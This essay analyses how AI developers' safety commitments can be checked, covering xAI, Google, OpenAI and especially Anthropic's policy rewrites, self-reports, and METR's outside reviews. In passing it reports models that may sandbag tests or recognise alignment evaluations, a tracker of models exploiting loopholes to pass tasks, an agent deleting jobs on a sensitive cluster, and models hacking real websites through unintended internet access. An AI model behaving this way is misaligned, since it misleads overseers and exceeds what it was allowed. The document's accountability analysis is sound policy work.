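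Precise rules can also measure the wrong thing. Stein-Perlman found that xAI had broken its limit, but he also thinks MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. It measures whether a model will lie under pressure, whereas the greater danger is a model with its own aims that behaves well because it recognises a test. The limit was also easier to meet than it looks, because refusals and evasions do not count as lies. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63% of the questions and answered only 14% honestly. Training models to score well on MASK might not make them any safer.

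Of the three companies, xAI is the easiest to prove in breach of its promise because it committed to a number. Other companies may respond by avoiding numbers, so forums should not treat a vague promise that nobody can prove broken as better than a precise one that a company broke.

An assessor can separate honest uncertainty from discretion by asking whether filling a gap in the commitment would take research or only a decision. Vagueness about measures and cut-offs is often honest, because nobody yet has a robust way to measure long-range autonomy or knows exactly which score on a virology test would make a model too dangerous to release. But OpenAI needed no experiment to write down whether autonomy was a condition of its safeguards. A company can also decide today which releases a rule covers, when the tests must be finished, who resolves doubts and whether it must publish its reasons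 for an exception. Leaving these things out preserves the company's discretion, even if the omission was careless.

A company can decide in advance how to handle genuine uncertainty. For example, it could promise to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless tests rule that out, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber capability. This would sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model, but everyone would know beforehand how the company would resolve doubts.

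A precise rule can still be revised. Tyler Johnston, Midas's founder, pointed out that SB 53 lets companies change their plans as needed, provided that they don't violate them or lie about them. A company can label a precise rule as provisional and replace it when a better test appears, as long as it makes the change before the release it affects. Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither updated its plan before the release nor admitted to departing from it. OpenAI published its clarification in the system card for the model in dispute.

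Outsiders may be unable to check even a precise commitment. xAI's 2025 framework set a limit of 1 in 20 on how often a model could answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The questions come from an internal benchmark, so an outsider could not repeat the test. Stein-Perlman also noted that xAI did not report whether Grok Code Fast 1 had met the limit.

### Rewriting Google's clause

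Google's promise to evaluate updates with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" could become:

> Before Google makes an updated model or mode available outside the company, the executive responsible for this framework must run all the framework's evaluations on it if (a) its underlying model differs from the one Google last evaluated, or (b) it scores at least 10 percentage points higher than that model on any public test in Annex A. If Google is unsure whether either condition applies, it will run the evaluations. On the day of release, Google will publish the results and identify the underlying model. The independent reviewer named in Annex B will decide any dispute within 14 days and publish the decision. Changes to this clause will apply only to releases at least 30 days after Google publishes them.

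The numbers are illustrative, but the clause has all six parts. If Annex A had included ARC-AGI-2, the Deep Think update would have exceeded the limit by more than 40 points, whichever model it was running on. Outsiders could have rerun the public test and looked for the results on the day of release. Unless the reviewer had access to the records, they would still have had to trust Google about which model the update was running on and how the company ran its own evaluations.

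The 10-point rule would sometimes require unnecessary tests, because a model can get much better at puzzles without becoming more dangerous. Google could then propose a better list for later releases. For Deep Think, the rule would probably have added little work, since Google says it ran additional evaluations anyway.

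## Who may rewrite the promise

The rewritten clause for Google delays any change by 30 days, because a company that controls the wording of a promise can avoid ever breaking it. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model above a capability threshold without a particular safeguard, and its next model reaches the threshold before the safeguard is ready. The company could hold the model back, or release it and break the promise. If it can also amend its policy, it can raise the threshold one day and release the model the next. Anyone who checks the release against the current policy will find that the company complied.

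Some amendments are improvements, so an assessor has to ask what each change did, when it was made and who could have stopped it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, which gives assessors a long record to examine.

### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

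Such a model needed stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, called ASL-3. If these weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security measures were in place.

Under a footnote to the promise, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

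Anthropic could also amend the policy. In its 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company called the commitments a "current best guess" and said changes needed the board's approval. A commenter on the announcement complained that Anthropic had presented the policy misleadingly, because the policy did not strictly require a pause.

### Small changes before the large one

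In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and its tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy specified. The new version of the policy doubled the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic said the lapses posed minimal risk and that rushing would have produced worse tests. Both claims are plausible, and the company disclosed the lapses voluntarily. Still, Anthropic found the lapses, judged the risk minimal and relaxed the rules without needing anyone else's agreement.

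The timing of version 2.2 is more awkward. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had or could request access to systems that process model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, so the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference. That may be right, but outsiders had only about a week to dispute it before the release.

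### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

The change is clearest in the rules for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Version 2.2 required security strong enough to stop a state from stealing such a model's weights. Version 3.0 lists comparable security among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, test its models and safeguards, and publish the findings. It could complete the research projects as planned and still not have adequate security against a state.

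Many of Anthropic's plans are now in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly and to "strive to avoid" making a goal easier simply because it cannot meet it. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the wording of former goals. One was to develop an internal method of finding ways around the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that worked at least as well as its public bounty programme. Anthropic reported that it finished in October 2026, almost three months early. Readers can see the original goals in the archive, but Anthropic decides whether it has met them.

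Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months to explain the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. These reports strengthen the information condition, but the rewrite also removed the clearest rule a forum could have used to judge the information.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The new policy still contains some commitments to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers the first three situations below, and the fourth follows from what it leaves out.

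| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until it matches their safety |
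| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last situation is the one Anthropic fears, and where a promise to pause would hurt it most. The policy does require the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that receives the company's safety reports, to explicitly approve a Risk Report if competitors' risks play a major role in a decision to go ahead.

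The rewrite also reversed the effect of uncertainty. Under the old footnote, Anthropic's safeguards stayed in force unless a competitor was behaving dangerously, so if Anthropic didn't know what its competitors were doing, it had to keep them. The first two commitments in the table now apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it has more freedom than before when it knows little about them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information and will have to use its judgement.

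The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was closer to Anthropic's old footnote. It let OpenAI reduce its safeguards if the company could rigorously confirm that another developer had built or released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI had to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. It said that Google's adoption of its measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Neither version required an outsider to agree that a competitor's conduct justified weaker safeguards, or to consent to an amendment. OpenAI has since rewritten its framework and may have changed its clause on other developers.

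### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic had amended the new policy four times by 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened the policy and others weakened it, and Anthropic gave reasons for most of them in its change logs.

| Version | Looser or harder to trigger | Stricter or more open |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | The AI research threshold means a doubling of overall progress, which doubling researchers' productivity might not produce | The text says outright that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it |
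| 3.2, 29 April | | The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May | For the most dangerous weapons, a model must be able to replace scarce experts, where "significantly help" was once enough | The threshold covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, where it once covered only far worse ones |
| 3.4, 8 July | Steady or slowing progress does not meet the AI research threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI; fewer employees may see the full reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has removed material from a public report |

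Anthropic's amendments to the AI research threshold in versions 3.1 and 3.4 both resolved doubts about its meaning in ways that made it harder to reach. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications. Its explanation for version 3.4 is reasonable, since it wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration rather than steady progress. The definition matters to people outside the company because crossing the threshold can oblige Anthropic to commission an outside review.

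The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose amendments. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, which can therefore object but not block them. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new text before it took effect, while version 3.4 allows publication on the day it takes effect.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

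The main argument for the rewrite is that AI companies face a collective action problem, in which a company acting alone may be unable to produce the outcome they would all prefer. On this argument, if Anthropic paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

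Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change from inside Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that his hopes for such policies had never depended on "ironclad" commitments. He had hoped, for instance, that governments would treat voluntary practices as a minimum when they wrote regulations. He also argued that a rule requiring a pause pressures a company to declare that its model lacks the capability that would trigger it.

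Anthropic had faced a judgement of this kind two weeks before the rewrite. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so the decision may have made little practical difference. The pressure Karnofsky describes is real, but instead of dropping the promise, Anthropic could have kept it and let an outsider decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

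Critics reply that people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but argued that it had still broken promises and made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other in future. In a second post he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

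Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on what it had promised. In an exchange under Karnofsky's post, one participant quoted an earlier description of such policies, which said that companies would delay development "if needed" to get safeguards in place. The participant argued that it would be odd to read into this an unstated exception for when competitors did not delay. Anthropic's defenders can point to the footnote, the amendment clause and the words "current best guess", from which a careful reader could have known that the promise might change. But Anthropic had put "public commitment" on the first page and the exception in a footnote, which allowed weaker safeguards only in response to a competitor's dangerous conduct. In the rewrite, Anthropic removed the general promise before it had shown that any competitor met that condition.

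### Whether explaining a change is giving account

Anthropic told the public what it was changing and why, which is the informing stage of accountability. A company that quietly ignores a rule skips this stage. There has also been some debate. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode listed the rewrite among his criticisms of the company, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered him at length. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

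Amodei chose to reply, though, and nobody outside the company, including Calvin, could reject his answer and restore the old rule. A company that publishes an amendment with its reasons is explaining its decision to a public that can criticise the change but not block it, so the forum condition isn't met. The amendment also limits later accountability, because a forum that examines Anthropic's next release will have only the weaker rule to apply.

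The collective action argument may justify releasing Anthropic from a promise when competitors are reckless, but it doesn't justify making Anthropic the sole judge of whether they are.

Anthropic's conduct has since been more cautious than its policy requires. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic dropped the promise so it would never have to slow down. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the pause has achieved its purpose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,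 says he hopes "to formalize over time" the steps the company has taken, but until that happens Anthropic can end the pause without amending any rule.

### Two documents for one company

Anthropic backed SB 53, California's law on AI safety frameworks, partly because it would make developers publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks and fine them for breaking those commitments. It cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of what companies were already doing. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). This framework describes how Anthropic assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and how it protects model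 weights and responds to incidents.

Calvin objects that the compliance framework is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and contains no binding provisions on models that a company uses only internally. Such models matter because a company can use its most capable system for research months before the public hears of it. Having two documents also lets a company keep its ambitious promises out of the legally enforceable one. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, it could argue that the law's penalties did not apply.

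A company's voluntary policy can reasonably go further than its legal compliance framework. The law defines "catastrophic risk" by specific thresholds, while Anthropic uses the term more generally, and a company that faced fines for every ambition might publish fewer of them. But this is a problem when a company earns public trust with the stronger document and answers to the state only for the weaker one. An assessor can check for this by looking in the compliance framework for each important promise in the voluntary policy. Any missing promise is backed, at best, by the company's reputation.

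### Safeguards against convenient amendments

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Anthropic's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Changing a rule just before the release it affects | Publication by the day the change takes effect |
| Public comparison of versions | Deleting a promise without readers noticing | A change log, and marked-up copies of some versions |
| Outside consent to weakening | Relaxing a rule because it has become inconvenient | The board decides after consulting the Trust |
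| No change during an examination | Rewriting the standard before the verdict | No rule |

The comparison takes the least effort of these, and Anthropic does it fairly well. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. But its page of past versions has marked-up copies for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, and none for 3.0, which changed the most. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to follow, so a list of every old commitment, with a note on whether the company had kept, weakened or dropped it, would have been more useful.

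A freeze during an examination doesn't have to stop a company from fixing a bad rule. The examiner can judge past conduct by the version in force at the time, while the company holds off on applying a weaker rule to new releases.

Notice and consent should apply only to changes that weaken a policy, because a company that discovers a new danger ought to be able to tighten its rules the same day. Someone must therefore decide which changes weaken the policy, and the company shouldn't decide alone. In version 3.3 of its policy, for example, Anthropic widened the range of weapons that its threshold covers but also raised the level of help that a model must be able to give to cross it. Whether the threshold became stricter overall depends on which models would cross one version and not the other, and an outsider would need Anthropic's test results to work that out.

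## What a company's own reports can establish

To tell whether Anthropic's amended weapons threshold was stricter, an outsider would need test results that only the company has. Most questions about whether a company kept a safety promise also depend on information held only by the company, so outsiders usually have to rely on self-reports, the company's own statements of what it did. Anthropic publishes several kinds of self-report.

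| Document | What readers can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| System card, published with a new model | Which dangerous abilities the company tested for, and the scores | Whether the tests brought out everything the model can do |
| Risk report, every three to six months | How the company judges the dangers of its models, including some unreleased ones | Whether it overlooked a danger or left one out |
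| Incident disclosure | That a particular failure happened | How many others happened |
| Misuse report | How people tried to misuse the models it caught them using | How much misuse it missed |
| Roadmap update | Which safety goals the company considers finished | Whether the work was any good |

A low score in a system card is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned models may "sandbag" tests, or deliberately underperform.

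Risk reports can also cover models that are never released and so might never get a system card. As Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 edition revealed "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and which the company will use only internally. But Anthropic also chooses which dangers a risk report assesses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that cyberattacks have no chapter or rating of their own. Yet incidents in cybersecurity tests were the main reason Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

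Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from seven areas, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic had disrupted the activity in every case, so the cases don't show how often misuse succeeds. Roadmap updates can disclose even less. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that the company finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, and sent it to company leadership. Outsiders know that the report exists but cannot judge its quality.

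Several of a company's documents may also amount to one source. For example, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), written for an international reporting scheme, answers a question about how the company classifies risks by referring readers to the company's website.

### Scores built on published evidence

Researchers have tried to turn this material into scores. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* covers the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments, in three rounds:

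- **July 2023:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- **September 2023:** Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI
- **July 2024:** Apple

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gives only relevant staff access to model weights. A company earned a point if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks and news reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

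The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect the commitments suited the earlier group's business better. Some of the later signatories develop few models of their own.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the scores it lists for individual companies fit 17%.) Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, with two points out of three, and only Anthropic had disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. Marking AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92.2%, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically.

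The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments, shortly after the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise.

Meta and xAI have since published fuller frameworks, but Mistral still had none when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using 37 indicators, evidence from before 4 June and a survey it sent to the companies.

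| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in half a year, even though it had published a framework. More companies had frameworks by 2026, but the institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

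### What silence means

A company that has published nothing about a promise may have broken it or kept it without saying so, and scores based on public evidence cannot distinguish between these cases. The White House researchers acknowledge this. A zero in their study means only that they found no adequate evidence, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish any. Google and Microsoft, for example, run huge cloud businesses and very probably watch for insider threats, but neither received the point for doing so.

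A score can also be too high, because a company can earn a point with a statement that nobody has checked. The researchers write that "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". They chose this method partly out of fairness, and it rewards openness. But OpenAI's score of 83% measures what it had documented, which could be more or less than what it had done.

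The safety index has a similar problem. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places, and answering was itself one of the 37 indicators. Careful companies are probably more willing to answer questions, and their answers probably gave the experts evidence that raised their grades, but we can't tell from the grades how much each effect contributed.

An assessor can reduce the ambiguity by checking whether the company promised to publish. If it did, as Google had with its reports on new models, failing to publish eventually breaks that promise. For other promises, the assessor has to ask the company. A useful answer would classify each promise as kept, broken, not applicable, or kept with the evidence withheld. The White House researchers recommend something close to this, that a company report what it did about each commitment six months after making it. On its website,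 Anthropic (2026) describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, a phrase that covers both promises it has kept and promises it hasn't.

Outsiders who can test a product themselves do not have to rely on the company's disclosures. The start-up Gray Swan runs a tracker that measures, among other things, how often models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such tests are good evidence of how released models behave, but they cannot show whether a company secured its weights or finished its own tests before a release.

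### Two failures that Anthropic reported

Anthropic listed four shortfalls in its October 2024 review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Two were the late tests and the missing safety margin. Anthropic had also replaced the tasks specified for testing autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an update. Finally, it had left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it is, but Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

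All four shortfalls concerned internal tests, so outsiders would have struggled to discover them. Anthropic deserves credit for listing them, but it also concluded that it needed a better process for tracking its compliance. If the old process was poor, Anthropic may have missed other shortfalls.

The August 2026 risk report disclosed a much larger failure. Anthropic uses blocking classifiers, programs that stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models' answers. The gap lasted about eleven months, from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal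 use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged.

In 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans to vet outside partners before relaxing safeguards for them. In this case, the vendors who supplied the contractors did the vetting, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about.

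Anthropic then had its Claude Sonnet 5 model search everything the contractors had typed. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search was sensible, but if Sonnet 5 had missed a dangerous conversation, no staff member would have read it.

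The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first risk report and rated the risk from its models as very low. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms in that report. It has since raised the February rating for chemical and biological weapons to "low", and wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The February report gave readers false reassurance even though, as far as anyone knows, Anthropic was not hiding the gap, because it had not yet found it.

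Other disclosures in the August report also show how much depends on what the company happens to notice. An AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster, and Anthropic learned of it only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It also learned from an outside tip that a few contractors on the feedback platforms had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work.

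The report moderately improved Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". He also doubts that the company would notice serious trouble. In 141,006 test runs, its models had internet access that Anthropic did not intend, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when it searched old records after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. US congressman Greg Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic had seen unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July. He complained in a follow-up letter that the company's reply did not address the question.

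Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. The rivals may have no such gaps, may not have looked for them, or may have found some and not disclosed them.

### How much a clean report is worth

When a company publishes a report without admitting any breach of a particular promise, how much that should reassure a reader depends on how often the company would have admitted a breach if there had been one. A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect.

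Imagine 1,000 promises of a similar kind, of which companies break 200, so the chance of a breach before anyone reports is 20%. The companies discover 60% of their breaches and publish 70% of those they discover, which means they publish 42% of the total, or 84 breaches. The other 116 are missing from the reports, 80 because nobody found them and 36 because the companies kept quiet. Clean reports therefore cover 916 promises, the 800 that companies kept and the 116 they broke. The chance that a promise with a clean report was broken is

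(0.20 × 0.58) ÷ (0.20 × 0.58 + 0.80) = 0.127, or about 12.7%.

Now suppose that an independent reviewer examines those 916 promises and would expose 80% of the remaining breaches. About 23 stay hidden.

| Evidence so far | Broken promises | Kept promises | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Clean self-report | 116 | 800 | 12.7% |
| Clean self-report and clean review | 23 | 800 | 2.8% |

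The calculation assumes that companies never report breaches that did not happen and that the reviewer makes no false accusations. It also assumes that each promise is clear enough that everyone agrees on what would breach it, and that the reviewer is as likely to expose a breach the company hid as one it never found. The last assumption is hard to meet because the reviewer needs access to records the company did not select and the freedom to publish the result. A reviewer who saw only the company's report might expose 10% of the remaining breaches, and the chance would then fall only from 12.7% to 11.5%.

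Even if the companies published every breach they discovered, but discovered only 60% of them, a clean report would leave a 9.1% chance of a breach. To lower that chance, they would have to detect more breaches, for example by logging more of what their models and contractors do.

In practice outsiders do not know the 42%, because they can count the breaches a company publishes but not the total. A company that has admitted embarrassing failures has at least shown that it sometimes reports them, so its next clean report deserves more weight than one from a company that has never admitted anything. The contractor case is evidence that Anthropic publishes what it finds, but also that it can take eleven months to find a breach.

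### Reasons for secrecy, and who could see more

Some of what a checker needs would be dangerous or unfair to publish. A list of unmonitored systems would help an attacker. Anthropic omitted specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public risk report to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where future models might learn of them. It also cites intellectual property as a reason for redactions in its roadmap. The White House researchers add that a company may hold information it cannot release on its own authority, such as material it has shared with a government.

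But companies don't have to keep everything about their security secret. At least one company had met each of the study's indicators on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed as much without helping thieves. Disclosing that an insider-threat programme exists would give thieves little help, though disclosing its methods might. The August risk report lists ten security controls and conceals the caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so readers learn that there are weaknesses without attackers learning where they are.

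Companies already give some audiences more information than others. Anthropic shares its unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), at METR, used Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In a policy proposal, Anthropic has recommended that developers publish their frameworks, system cards and risk reports but report critical safety incidents to the government. It also concedes in the proposal that transparency alone is not enough.

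A fuller division might look like this:

| Audience | What it would receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Whether the company kept each promise, the dates and general nature of any failures, and the reason for each redaction |
| An independent reviewer bound to confidentiality | The full report, the test records, and logs that the reviewer selects |
| A government agency able to protect secrets | Weaknesses the company hasn't fixed yet, and detailed results of weapons tests |

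Much of the secrecy could also be temporary, because describing a security gap does less harm once the company has closed it. That is how Anthropic could disclose the contractor failure four months after fixing it.

The public still has to trust that the redactions don't conceal the most important facts. Someone who has read both versions can help by stating publicly whether the redacted one gives a fair picture. Anthropic tried something similar with its own model, Mythos 5, giving it access to internal messages, documents and code and asking whether the report's section on misalignment omitted or over-redacted anything. In its review, which Anthropic published, the model called the section largely faithful. But it objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, and said the company could have published an abstracted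 version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report with the incident still redacted.

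## What outside reviewers add, and on whose terms

Anthropic could call Mythos 5's objection to a redaction fair and still keep the redaction, because its own model had no say in what the company published. An outside organisation can at least complain in public. How much its involvement should reassure anyone depends on what it did for the company and the terms it accepted.

People use "external" for three activities: testing a company's model, reviewing its report, and verifying its claims. Suppose a company writes that its monitoring system examines everything its AI agents do. An outsider who tests the model learns what it can do, but nothing about the monitoring. A reviewer of the report can judge whether such monitoring would make the model safe, but may have to trust the company's description of it. To verify the claim, an outsider would have to pick some agents, look for their activity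 in the monitoring logs, and know in advance how many gaps would make the claim false.

Six questions help to show how far the company controls the result.

| Question | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer? | The company picks a friendly one, or drops one that criticised it |
| Who pays? | The reviewer softens its verdict to keep the money |
| What did the reviewer see? | The company leaves the problem out of the evidence it provides |
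| Who controls redactions? | Readers get the verdict without the reasons |
| What may the reviewer publish? | The company blocks an unfavourable review |
| Must the company respond? | The company ignores the criticism |

Researchers have studied experimentally, in other industries, how it matters who pays the reviewer. The answer is fairly good for METR, which did the reviews described below. It is funded by donations and takes no fees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free use of their models. The answers to the other questions have varied from one review to the next.

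### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's verdict | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Agreed that the risk was low | The models might reason "instinctively" toward bad aims without the tests revealing it |
| March 2026 | The same, for Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed | The model may have recognised the tests of its alignment |
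| May 2026 | The risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agreed, but not because of Anthropic's evidence | A staff survey showed little about the risk |
| November 2026 | The risk from automated research is low | Agreed, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold | The public report understated how fast AI was speeding up research |

For the October 2025 review, METR read both the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report and received more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. It found the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic revised its report during the process, and METR revised its review.

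Readers can't easily tell what a reviewer achieved when the company may have fixed the worst problems before anyone else saw them. In March and May, METR handled this better by publishing two reviews each time, one of the report as METR had received it and one of a version with the changes it expected Anthropic to publish. METR recommended that readers use the first.

The March review also shows a problem with reviewing a model after its release. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident, so part of the evidence for the safety argument came from the release it was supposed to justify.

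In May, METR checked a claim by Anthropic against the data, a small piece of verification, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". The sample was also small, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

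METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four reviews. The simplest explanation is that the risks were low. But METR's agreement also means nobody knows what Anthropic would do if a reviewer rejected its conclusion.

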